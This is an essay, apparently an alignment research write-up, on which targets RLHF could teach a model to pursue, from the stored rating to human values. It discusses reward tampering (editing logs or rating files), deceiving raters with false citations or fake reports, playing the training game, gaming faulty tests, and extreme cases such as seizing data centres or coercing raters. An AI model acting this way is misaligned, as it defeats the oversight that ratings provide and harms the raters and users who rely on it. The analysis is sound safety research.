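# What a model trained on human ratings could learn to pursue: the recorded label, the rater's judgment, informed approval, reflective approval or human values

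## Five things that human ratings could teach a model to pursue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. People compare two or more of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Developers use RLHF where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, which is the case for much of what people ask chatbots to do. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the preference data a proxy signal.

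A model that gets high ratings might have learned to pursue any of five things: the recorded rating itself, the rater's approval, what the rater would approve of with more facts, what the rater would approve of with more time to think, or the things that matter to people, which were the reason for collecting ratings. On an ordinary task, a model pursuing any of them would give the same answer, so good behaviour on ordinary tasks doesn't show which one the model has learned to pursue.

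### From a choice to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. A contractor watched two one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour and took three to five seconds on average to respond. The contractor could pick a clip, call a tie, or decline to compare. Software recorded the answer in a database as a triple made up of the two clips and a pair of weights. The weights put everything on the preferred clip, or were split evenly for a tie. The database left out comparisons that the contractor declined. So even in this simple set-up, what the contractor said is separate from what the database holds, and the learning algorithm has access only to the database.

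In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 across a broad range of tasks and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs and trained a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer in a pair the contractor had preferred. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model answered another set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

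The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the database. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A gap in Elo points predicts the chance of winning a chess game in much the same way.

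The formula allows for carelessness by assuming that raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, mostly when the scores are close. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human responds at random, since people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference in scores. The formula doesn't account for mistakes that raters share. If raters reliably prefer answers with an impressive but false citation, the fit gives those answers a higher score, just as it would if they were better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a tractable way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimize, and doesn't claim that human values really are a single number.

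The recorded label also leaves out some of the rater's judgment. Lambert notes that some early language-model projects let raters indicate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the result to a binary signal for training the reward model. The preferred answer may also be a bad one, since the rater only compared it with the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong.

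To save money, most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were labelled by only one contractor each. When several contractors labelled the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". The instructions, the pay and the people who asked for the ratings had all shaped those preferences.

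### Five candidate targets

A model's *target* is whatever its choices are directed at. Human ratings could teach a model to pursue any of five targets, and what it does when those targets favour different actions shows which one it has.

The *recorded label* is the rating as the training system stores it and uses it to compute reward. It exists physically, as a row in a database or a number being sent to the training code.

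The *rater's judgment* is what a particular rater actually says about an output, given what they saw and how much time they had.

*Informed approval* is what the same rater, with the same values, would say on understanding every relevant fact, including whatever the model knows.

*Reflective approval* is what the rater would endorse after long reflection, under conditions the rater accepts. The rater's values may change during that reflection.

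*Human values* are what matters to people, whether or not any rating captures it. Some philosophers define human values by reflective approval, which makes the last two candidates the same. Others think that even a patient and well-informed person could reflect for years and still be wrong about human values.

A model that pursues the reward model's score belongs with the recorded label rather than in a sixth category, because engineers fit the reward model to recorded labels and reinforcement learning pushes its score up. But the score is also an estimate of what a rater would say about outputs that nobody has rated, and the estimate has errors of its own. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model raises the score for them, which can happen even if no rater ever liked such an output. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History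 and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe reward models as optimization targets rather than accurate representations of human values.

Each candidate after the first is defined by changing the one before it. The recorded label is what the software stored, and the rater's judgment is what the person said before the software stored it. Informed approval is what the person would say if they had the missing facts. Reflective approval is what they would say if they also had time for their values to change. Human values are what the person's verdict was about, rather than the verdict itself.

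These steps differ in kind. The step from judgment to label is causal, because a person's click produces the record. The judgment and the label are both events in the world, so a capable enough system could interfere with either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists ways to do this, including rewriting the reward function's code, which interferes with the recorded label, and influencing the users who train a learned reward model, which affects the rater's judgment.

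Unlike actual approval, informed and reflective approval are counterfactual. They depend on what someone would say in circumstances that may never arise, so a model has no click to intercept or file to overwrite. Designers have tried to exploit this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses training schemes that make the true reward a hidden quantity, which the system can estimate but not influence.

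Informed approval has two problems as a target. It is a hypothetical verdict, so a model can misjudge it, either by honest mistake or in its own favor, and no recorded event will correct the error. The definition also has to specify the time at which the rater's values are taken. If informed approval means what the rater would say given the values they hold next year, a model could change the verdict by influencing those values in the meantime. Using the values the rater holds at the time of the request prevents this.

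### How the list compares with Gabriel's

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible answers to the question of what AI *should* align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. The five targets above are instead things a model might learn to pursue from ratings, whether or not anyone wants it to. The recorded label has no counterpart in Gabriel's list because nobody proposes it as a goal.

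Elsewhere the two lists match fairly well. Revealed preferences, which Gabriel infers from a person's behaviour, are closest to the rater's judgment, though a rating is a stated opinion as well as a choice. Informed preferences are what a person would want if "rational and informed", which is informed approval plus a requirement to reason well. Interests, meaning what is objectively good for someone, are one account of part of what matters to people. Under Gabriel's last item, values, the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

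Instructions and intentions enter the rating process indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and acknowledged that the labeler's guess could differ from what that person intended.

One of Gabriel's objections explains why informed approval and reflective approval need separate entries. Following Hume, Gabriel points out that people can have full information and reason soundly about how to achieve their aims, even if those aims are cruel or self-destructive. A malicious rater who had all the facts would still give a malicious verdict. Only a process that can change the rater's aims might lead to a different one.

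### A summary with a bad citation

Suppose someone asks a model to summarise the research on whether a later school day improves pupils' exam grades, and the model writes two drafts. The honest draft reports that the evidence is mixed. The other cites a large study as having found higher grades. The study is real, but it measured how long pupils slept, not their grades. The model had the study's full text when it wrote both drafts.

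A rater has ten minutes to compare two drafts, and reading the study that one of them cites would take an hour. The rater prefers the draft with the citation because it is more definite and looks better sourced, and the software stores that preference. If the rater had known what the study measured, they would have preferred the honest draft.

The table compares this case with three variants. If a variant doesn't mention an error, both drafts are accurate and differ only in clarity or emphasis.

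| Case | Recorded label | Rater's judgment | Informed approval | Reflective approval | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary: one draft is clearer | The clearer draft | The clearer draft | The clearer draft | The clearer draft | The clearer draft |
| Hidden error: the rater has no time to check the citation | The draft with the bad citation | The draft with the bad citation | The honest draft | The honest draft | The honest draft |
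| Editable record: the model can write to the file of ratings | Change the stored rating to top marks | The clearer draft; editing the file gains nothing | The clearer draft, file left alone | The clearer draft, file left alone | The clearer draft, file left alone |
| Change of mind: the rater cares only about grades now, but after long reflection would also value sleep for its own sake | The draft that leads with grades | The draft that leads with grades | The draft that leads with grades | The draft that gives sleep equal room | The same, if reflective approval defines human values; otherwise an open question |

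In the ordinary case all the columns agree, so no amount of data from such cases could distinguish the targets. Each of the other rows is a *separating situation*, where two targets favour different actions, and each row splits the list of targets at a different place.

A model that pursues the rater's judgment gains nothing by editing the record, but it would gain by flattering the rater or burying the weak point in a long paragraph. In the last row, more facts don't help because the rater already knows that pupils slept longer and doesn't yet think it matters.

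### How often two targets disagree, and how much it costs

Two quantities that measure the gap between a pair of targets are easily confused. The *disagreement rate* is the share of situations, under a stated distribution, in which the two targets rank the options differently. The rate depends heavily on the distribution. The rate between the rater's judgment and informed approval may be close to zero on summaries of a paragraph the rater can see in full, and high on summaries of fifty papers.

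*Regret* is how much is lost by one target's standard when a model maximizes another. If $U$ measures value by the standard that counts, and $V$ is what the model maximizes, then

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\text{best option by } U) - U(\text{best option by } V)\,\big]$$

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses this sense when it refers to the regret, under one reward function, of following the policy optimal for another.

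Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for summaries, and informed approval determines what each draft is worth. For 999 of them, the rater's judgment and informed approval favor the same draft, which is worth 1. The remaining request concerns drug doses. The honest draft is also worth 1, but the rater prefers a draft with a hidden error, a clinic acts on it, and the result is worth −5,000. The disagreement rate is only 0.1%. A model that maximized informed approval would achieve a total of 1,000, while one that maximized the rater's judgment would achieve 999 − 5,000 = −4,001. The regret is 5,001 in total, or about 5 per request, when a typical request is worth 1.

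Targets can also disagree often while the total regret stays small. If two targets differ by 0.01 points on each of 400 requests out of 1,000, their disagreement rate is 40% and the total regret is 4 points.

The stakes are not the only reason disagreements between targets matter, because a maximizer also tends to select the cases where the targets disagree. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts of a summary. The rater's judgment and informed approval put 999 of them in the same order. The remaining draft contains a striking false citation and ranks first by the rater's judgment but last by informed approval. The two targets disagree on the 999 pairs that include this draft, which is 0.2% of the 499,500 possible pairs. A test on random pairs would show about 99.8% agreement, but a system that returns the rater's favourite draft would return the worst one by informed approval.

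*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can show only that a learned reward function is accurate on the distribution the test data came from, and that optimizing the function changes that distribution. Numerical closeness to the intended reward function is no safer a guide, because multiplying any non-constant reward function by a tiny positive number and by its negative gives two functions that have almost identical values but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

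Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on versions of one preference dataset with different shares of the labels flipped at random. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the others as imperfect proxies, and optimized a language model against every one. Accuracy, the complement of the disagreement rate on pairs, only partly predicted regret. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the system picked the best of several samples and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different regret.

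I expect real raters to be a harder case, because these errors were random flips, while a rater who can't check citations in ten minutes errs in the same direction every time.

### Having a concept and pursuing it

A model can understand a target without pursuing it. If asked whether the sleep study supports a claim about grades, the model from the example may correctly answer no. That shows it has the concept of a citation that fails to support its claim, and perhaps a good idea of what an informed rater would think of one. But it may still include such a citation in its next summary, and only the summary is evidence of which target it pursues.

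In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker considers an AI trained on examples of human happiness. The speaker separates the question of whether some of its internal processing uses a human-like concept of happiness from the question of whether some planning process takes that concept as its goal and drives behaviour accordingly. The speaker guesses yes to the first and no to the second, and expects such a system to pursue its concept of the rating process. Other researchers dispute that guess, but the two questions are still separate, so even good evidence that a model represents human values is not yet evidence that it acts on them.

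The same speaker goes on to show that "the rating process" is ambiguous. The model's concept of it might be a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world and gives a thumbs up or down, in which case the model arranges whatever the snapshots will capture. If the concept refers to the actual raters in their building, the model forces their fingers onto the approval button. If it refers to the place in the software that records the button press, the model fills the database with approvals and leaves the raters alone.

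## The case that training selects the rater's judgment or the recorded label

Raters make systematic mistakes, and a model that goes along with those mistakes gets higher ratings than one that gives people what they would want if they knew better. Several researchers conclude that enough training on ratings will produce a model that pursues ratings. Their argument combines a claim about prediction, which is close to a theorem, with a much less certain claim about motivation.

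### Predicting the rater's mistakes

In June 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Under "lethality 20", he notes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict ratings well will learn those errors too, because leaving them out makes its predictions worse.

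Suppose a rater with ten minutes to compare two summaries prefers the one with an impressive but false citation, and thousands of comparisons go this way. A predictor that assumes raters choose the more accurate summary will get these cases wrong, while one that assumes they choose the summary that looks more accurate after ten minutes' reading will get them right. A better learning algorithm can't change this, because the second predictor describes the raters better.

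Random errors matter much less here than errors that raters share. A reader's comment under *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives the example of asking people the most they would pay to save one child from leukaemia. Most will say there is no limit, but a health service that took this answer literally would spend its whole budget on one patient.

In entries 18 and 19 of his list, Yudkowsky extends the worry from the rater to the recorded label. He points out in entry 18 that a system can get a high reward signal by doing good work, but also by deceiving the people who send the signal or replacing them with something else that sends it. In entry 19, he says nobody knows how to use rewards to direct a system at things in the world rather than at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

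Lethality 20, though, only covers what happens if a system learns the source of the ratings perfectly and then maximizes it. It leaves open whether training produces such a system. According to entry 16 of the same list, training hard on an exact objective doesn't make a system pursue that objective. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. It therefore takes a further argument to get from what a system learns to predict to what it pursues.

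### From predicting ratings to pursuing them

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a 2023 dialogue between John Wentworth and Eli Tyre. Wentworth expects an AI to have a human-like concept of happiness but to pursue its concept of the rating process instead.

Tyre asks whether a trillion examples of happy situations would give an AI a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth thinks the AI would form that concept without any labelled examples. Happiness may be a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners form because it summarizes what is relevant far from its source. The AI would also form a concept of whatever produces its ratings. Wentworth then assumes that training makes the AI plan toward one of its concepts. On that assumption, planning toward ratings earns at least as much reward as planning toward happiness, and more when the two favour different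 actions, because training rewards the rating.

Wentworth thinks such differences are common. Queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of a visitor's memory of it. If visitors rate the day that evening, a planner aiming for high ratings would add another roller coaster and let the queues grow, while a planner aiming to improve how the day felt at the time would shorten the queues and get lower ratings.

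Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many tasks. When the evaluators are wrong about a fact and the model knows better, honesty lowers its reward. A model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, for example, would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean disregarding what people intend whenever doing so raises reward. With more thoughtful raters, the model could still earn reward from the mistakes that thoughtful people make. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contained no situation in which the model could see that deceit would earn more.

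Tyre asks Wentworth about that limiting case, in which the raters are omniscient. Wentworth agrees that the pressure toward ratings would roughly disappear. But "happy humans" and "ratings indicating happy humans" would then match perfectly throughout training, though they could still differ later. Something other than reward, perhaps which concept is simpler, would determine which one the AI pursued.

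Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than Wentworth about whether AIs will share human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth reads Yudkowsky as expecting AIs to think in concepts so alien that human ones have no faithful translation, and gives that view a 10–20% chance of being basically right. Yudkowsky replies in the comments that an AI might well have a recognisable concept of an electron. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". He thinks human values depend heavily on such internals.

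Yudkowsky adds that more of the disagreement probably comes from his doubt that machine learning can reliably direct an AI at any goal its builders choose, even one it has a concept for. Wentworth replies that they hardly differ on that point. If Yudkowsky is right about alien concepts, a model trained on ratings could end up pursuing none of the five candidate targets. Lethality 20 would still remove the hope that a sufficiently good learner would look past the ratings to what people meant by them.

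### How much evidence the disagreements carry

An idealized Bayesian learner shows how strongly data can favour the rater's judgment. It starts with odds between two hypotheses and, after each comparison, multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the recorded label. One hypothesis is that labels follow the rater's judgment with probability $p$, and the other is that they follow informed approval with the same probability. The remaining $1-p$ allows for slips. Suppose the labels in fact follow the rater.

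When both targets favour the same draft, both hypotheses predict the same label, so the label doesn't change the odds between them. All the evidence comes from cases where the targets favour different drafts. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes the same obstacle in testing a finished model.

In a disagreement, the label matches the rater with probability $p$ and multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$ in favour of the rater hypothesis. Otherwise it divides them by the same factor. Measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, the average gain is

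$$p\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} = (2p-1)\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.9$, each label that matches the rater adds $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of evidence for the rater's judgment, and each label that doesn't match subtracts the same amount. Suppose the two targets disagree on 5,000 out of 100,000 comparisons. About 4,500 of those labels will match the rater and 500 won't. The net of 4,000 labels gives about 12,700 bits, which multiplies the odds by a number with more than 3,800 digits.

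The starting odds could favour informed approval, because a common convention halves a hypothesis's odds for every extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose the rater hypothesis is informed approval plus a description of the rater's mistakes. Informed approval then comes out ahead only if the mistakes take more than 12,700 bits to describe, which is about 1,600 characters of plain text. "Rarely opens the sources, trusts confident wording, likes length" takes 64 characters. This is why it matters that the errors in lethality 20 can be described briefly. A complete account of one person's quirks might be very long, but the learner can gain most of the evidence from a short, incomplete one.

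Collecting more comparisons from the same raters weakens the case for informed approval, since ten times as many comparisons yield ten times as many bits against it. Noisier labels weaken that evidence. At $p = 0.6$, each disagreement supplies only 0.12 bits, and 5,000 of them supply about 585. Real labels seem to fall between this value of $p$ and the earlier one. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each followed a shared verdict and made errors independently, $p$ would be about 0.84, and 5,000 disagreements would supply roughly 8,100 bits. A favourable prior can still outweigh the evidence when disagreements are few enough and labels noisy enough, and the case for human values uses this possibility.

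A disagreement between the rater's verdict and an informed one can affect what a model learns only if the model can detect it. A model that can't recognize that the sleep study never measured grades has no informed verdict to compare with the rater's. Models should therefore detect more of these disagreements as they learn more, even if the raters and their instructions stay the same.

The calculation doesn't separate the rater's judgment from the recorded label. If the software stores every click correctly, the two never disagree in the data, so the data provide zero bits for distinguishing them.

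### What the calculation leaves out

Real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights in small steps toward a better score. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often this training arrives at a given function, for a range of networks and datasets. It compared that frequency with the function's Bayesian probability, which is how probable the function is if someone draws the weights at random and keeps only the draws that fit the data. The Bayesian probability explained most of the variation in how often training found each function, with smaller differences that depended on training settings. Treating a trained network as the result of Bayesian learning is therefore a reasonable first approximation.

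Training does not always select the feature that best predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its *availability*, roughly how easily a network picks it up. In experiments on image classification and simpler data, deep networks relied on available features more than a statistically optimal classifier would, sometimes over more predictive ones. With ratings, this could help or hinder a model in learning the rater's judgment. Confident wording and tidy references are easy to pick up, and hurried raters reward them. A detailed model of what a particular rater knows is much harder to learn, so a network might learn to pursue neither the rater's judgment nor informed approval, and instead just produce answers with tidy references.

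*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) suggests that in such a network, a hard-to-learn predictor might overtake easier ones because it predicts better. The experiment gave a classifier of bird photographs two shortcuts with predictability scores of 0.78 and 0.95. The network at first learned the stronger shortcut more slowly than the true label, yet that shortcut affected its test predictions more. This is one experiment on birds, but it shows the pattern that the rater hypothesis needs.

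A larger omission is that the language model is trained on the reward model's scores, not the labels, and only on scores for answers it tries. If it never invents a citation, it can't learn from the scores that invented citations are rewarded. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the strategies a model happens to explore at the start can determine which one it ends up with. By contrast, *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a mathematical toy model in which more varied training tasks let reward-seeking reasoning become dominant even from a very low starting probability, though the lower that probability, the more variety is needed.

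The evidence can also change a model's beliefs without changing its goal. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris discuss a coding model that loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Training might make the model want to pass faulty tests, or it might make the model believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Similarly, a summarizing model could fit all 5,000 disagreements by concluding that people like impressive references, whether or not they are accurate, while still trying to give people what they want. If the model is then convinced that people don't want false references, it should stop supplying them if it only had a mistaken belief, but if it pursues ratings, it should stop only where it expects a rater to check.

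### Several things that "the rating" could mean

Several events occur together every time a person rates an answer, and a model that has learned to pursue ratings could have learned to pursue any of them. Cotra gives three readings of "maximize reward", each of which leads a sufficiently powerful system to a different harmful act. Wentworth gives three readings of "the rating process", which partly overlap with Cotra's.

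| What the model pursues | Who proposes it | What a very capable model would do | Nearest of the five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number stored for the episode | Cotra | Seize the data centre, edit the number and defend it | Recorded label |
| People entering a high number | Cotra | Take those people hostage | Rater's judgment, as a physical act |
| People believing that the model does good work | Cotra | Control everything they see, or alter their minds | Rater's judgment, as an opinion |
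| A hypothetical person's verdict on a few snapshots | Wentworth | Perfect whatever the snapshots would capture | Rater's judgment, made hypothetical |
| The actual raters pressing a button | Wentworth | Force their fingers onto it | Rater's judgment, as a physical act |
| The software's record of the press | Wentworth | Fill the database with approvals | Recorded label |

Wentworth's list has no counterpart to Cotra's reading in terms of belief. A model that pursues high marks would succeed if it took a rater hostage and forced them to enter top marks. This would not work for a model that pursues the rater's good opinion, which would do far better with fake bug reports and made-up activity logs.

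The hypothetical viewer's verdict differs from the other targets on Wentworth's side. Like informed approval, it is counterfactual, but the viewer knows only what the snapshots show. A model that pursued this verdict would have no reason to tamper with the real raters or the database. It would have a strong reason to stage scenes for the snapshots, which protecting the rating software would not prevent.

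Wentworth thinks people would be luckiest if the system pursued the rating recorded in software, since it could achieve that goal with a database and ignore them, though it might then try to build more databases. In ordinary training, a system earns the same reward whether it pursues the rater's good opinion, the click that expresses it or the record of that click, because each leads to the next.

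### Closeness to the cause of selection

We can learn something about these readings from causal structure that we could not learn from the Bayesian calculation. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Arrows run from the agent's actions to the passed tests and the score, from those to the reward, and from the reward to *influence through deployment*, which is how much the part of the network behind those actions will shape behaviour once the company deploys the model. That influence affects the world in the long run.

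How strongly training favours a motivation can be judged by where its goal sits on the diagram and whether competently pursuing that goal would also raise influence. Reward is the only cause of influence in this simple diagram, so a model that maximizes reward also maximizes its influence. Passing *correct* tests lies further back in the causal chain, and an agent that cares only about those tests gives up the points available for passing faulty tests and for pleasing the reward model. The further a goal lies from reward, the more ways of earning reward it leaves unused, so goals close to reward have an advantage. For example, a model that seeks informed approval gives up the reward it could earn with the false citation.

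If we apply the diagram to training like InstructGPT's, the opinion a contractor would have had of a new answer has no effect on the reward, because the reward model scores the answer and no contractor reads it. A model that seeks that opinion will still usually be rewarded, since answers a contractor would like usually score well. But where the reward model predicts contractors' opinions wrongly, the reward follows the score. This training therefore favours pursuing the score, and with it the recorded label, over the rater's judgment. Collecting new ratings and refitting the reward model would narrow the gap between the score and that judgment.

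A model could also learn to pursue a stored number other than the one used to update it. Suppose the training system writes each reward to a log file and uses a separate copy to update the model. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a model that wants the logged number to be high. While it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass tests, which raises both numbers, so training reinforces the motivation. Once it can edit the log, it may do that instead, but the edit earns no reinforcement because the copy used for the update doesn't change. Training under tight permissions can therefore reinforce a goal that leads to tampering later under looser ones. If the model could edit the copy used for the update, training would reinforce the tampering.

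Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), also by Mallen, defines several goals that lie this close to reward. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* chooses actions that raise the reward for the current episode, where an episode is a set of actions that share one reward. A *return-on-the-action seeker* chooses each action for its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

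$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return equals the reward on the episode. A *deployment influence seeker* tries to shape what the model does in deployment and will give up reward to do so. Only the first two fit well in the recorded-label category.

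The diagram also weakens the claim that training must select for pursuit of the rating. Mallen and Shlegeris find two other kinds of motivation that training can favour just as strongly. A model with some unrelated long-term goal may earn high reward so that it is deployed and can pursue that goal. A mixture of narrower motives can also lead a model to earn full reward. So the argument from selection counts against informed approval and human values wherever ratings are wrong, but it doesn't show that a model will pursue the rating itself.

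Selection is also not the only influence on what a model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris treat it like the evidence in Bayesian inference, to be combined with what the network was already inclined to learn. Many current models probably never learn certain kinds of cheating that training would have rewarded, because they never try them. Developers can also make the intended goal very salient to the model, which may make the model more inclined to learn it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect their diagram to be of little use if what a model learns depends heavily on what it learned earlier, as when a few early penalties stop it from ever trying a cheat again.

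### Would training punish seizing the raters?

Tyre's main objection in the dialogue with Wentworth is that training would penalize exactly the behavior in the frightening examples. If a model in a simulation locks people into suits that press the approval button, raters who see this will give it terrible ratings. Tyre argues that enough of these cases, including some with knives, guns and other methods, should teach the model that violating people's bodily autonomy is bad.

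Wentworth replies that a model pursuing ratings wouldn't lock people in suits in the simulation, because it would reason that those people are simulated and that the real raters outside would mark it down. Training reinforces that reasoning. After deployment, the people in front of the model are the real raters, so the same reasoning favors locking them in suits, which produces excellent ratings. The model needs an accurate picture of how its training works, including the fact that training uses simulations, but it doesn't need a long-term plan or an intention to deceive anyone.

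Tyre then considers whether a simple rule like "don't hurt the humans" might take hold early in training and survive. The rule fits the examples, and at that stage the model won't have a detailed picture of its raters. Tyre recognizes that this would require the model to generalize far enough but not too far. A model that generalizes too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but not learn the same about birch-handled ones. If it generalizes all the way to the process behind the ratings, the rule has no independent influence on its behavior.

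Wentworth grants that an AI could have ingrained urges of this kind, as people do, but expects them to matter less as systems become more general. He argues that an intelligence is general because it models the world and searches for plans, and that a search directed at ratings will find the cases the urges don't cover. Tyre isn't persuaded that generality works this way, and offers GPT-4 as an example of a fairly general system that is probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre eventually accepts the argument as a good guess about very advanced systems, but expects reality to be strange in ways neither has predicted.

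Tyre's order of events is doubtful for language models. They are trained on text about cruelty to people, reward models and human raters before anyone rates their first answer. Cotra expects a sufficiently capable model to find "I am a machine learning model" about as obvious as the fact that dropped objects fall. A simple rule against harming people may still come to guide behaviour first, since the examples reward it from the start, but there may not be a long period in which the model knows nothing about its raters.

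## The case that training selects human values

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers. To predict that writing well, it has to learn something about what people want and what upsets them. If human values are already among the concepts it has learned, training on ratings might only have to select them, which should take far less data than teaching them from scratch.

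John Wentworth made this case in *Alignment By Default* in 2020, three years before the dialogue with Tyre. Even then he gave it only about a 10% chance of working. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the idea by imagining someone who points to one power socket and then another for a stranger who doesn't share their language. The stranger will think of power sockets. Hardly anyone would think of "places where it would be unwise to put a screwdriver", although that fits both examples too.

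### From prediction to values

Wentworth starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they will do, so in a sense it contains everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could use it to direct an AI toward those values, because nothing in it marks which combination of its variables corresponds to them. Wentworth calls this correspondence the *embedding* of values in the model, and a model that predicts perfectly may still lack a simple embedding.

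Real neural networks support the case better than the simulation does, at least for trees. Many of them have one neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees, even though nobody labelled any trees during training. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The presence of an oak affects things on the far side of a field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't. A network doesn't have room to keep track of every molecule, so it represents only the fact that the oak is there.

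Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple embedding of human values. He expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Evolution assembled human values out of a jumble of instincts, which might seem to make a simple embedding unlikely, but Wentworth answers that evolution assembled trees in the same way.

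The pretrained model is then trained on feedback, and any data about what people want is an imperfect proxy for their values. If the data are so noisy that human values fit them about as well as an exact description of the raters' behaviour, the model can score well by using the concept of human values it already has. Training may never lead it to model the raters instead, even though that would score slightly better. The system would then be using, as Wentworth puts it, "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

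This only works if the data is good enough for the learner to see that human values are relevant, but bad enough that the learner can't see the details of how people collected the data. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that a learner could tell the two apart with even a little data. Developers might still find a suitable objective by trying many and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want.

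If the simple embedding exists, Wentworth gives the rest of the path a 10–20% chance. Combined with the 70% chance that it exists, that makes 7–14%, or about 10% overall, and he guesses half that in the long term. He most expects the trial and error to cause failure, because it selects systems for seeming to work, whether or not they do, and nothing in the scenario would detect this. The long shot still attracts him because success would be so valuable. An AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without passing on a slightly wrong goal for them to make worse.

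### How wide the window is

The idealized Bayesian learner that compared the rater's judgment with informed approval can compare it with human values by the same formula. Suppose labels follow the rater's judgment with probability $p = 0.55$, which is barely better than a coin. Each comparison on which the rater's judgment and human values disagree then adds, on average,

$$(2 \times 0.55 - 1)\log_2\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

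in favour of the rater's judgment. If the two disagree on 5,000 out of 100,000 comparisons, the total is about 145 bits, where labels with $p = 0.9$ would give 12,700. A description of the rater's mistakes now has to fit into 18 characters of plain text to be worth its cost. "Likes long answers" just fits. The earlier 64-character description of a rater's habits costs 512 bits, so this learner would stay with human values.

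To learn human values, the learner also needs enough evidence to prefer them to the hypothesis that the labels are coin flips. The same 100,000 comparisons favour human values over coin flips by about 578 bits. That is plenty if it takes 100 bits to pick out the concept of human values inside the pretrained model (a guess, for illustration). A learner without pretraining would have to describe human values from scratch. That could take millions of bits, in which case these labels would provide far too little evidence.

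The table shows the lower and upper limits of the window for a disagreement rate of 5%, when picking out human values takes 100 bits and the rater's mistakes take a further 512.

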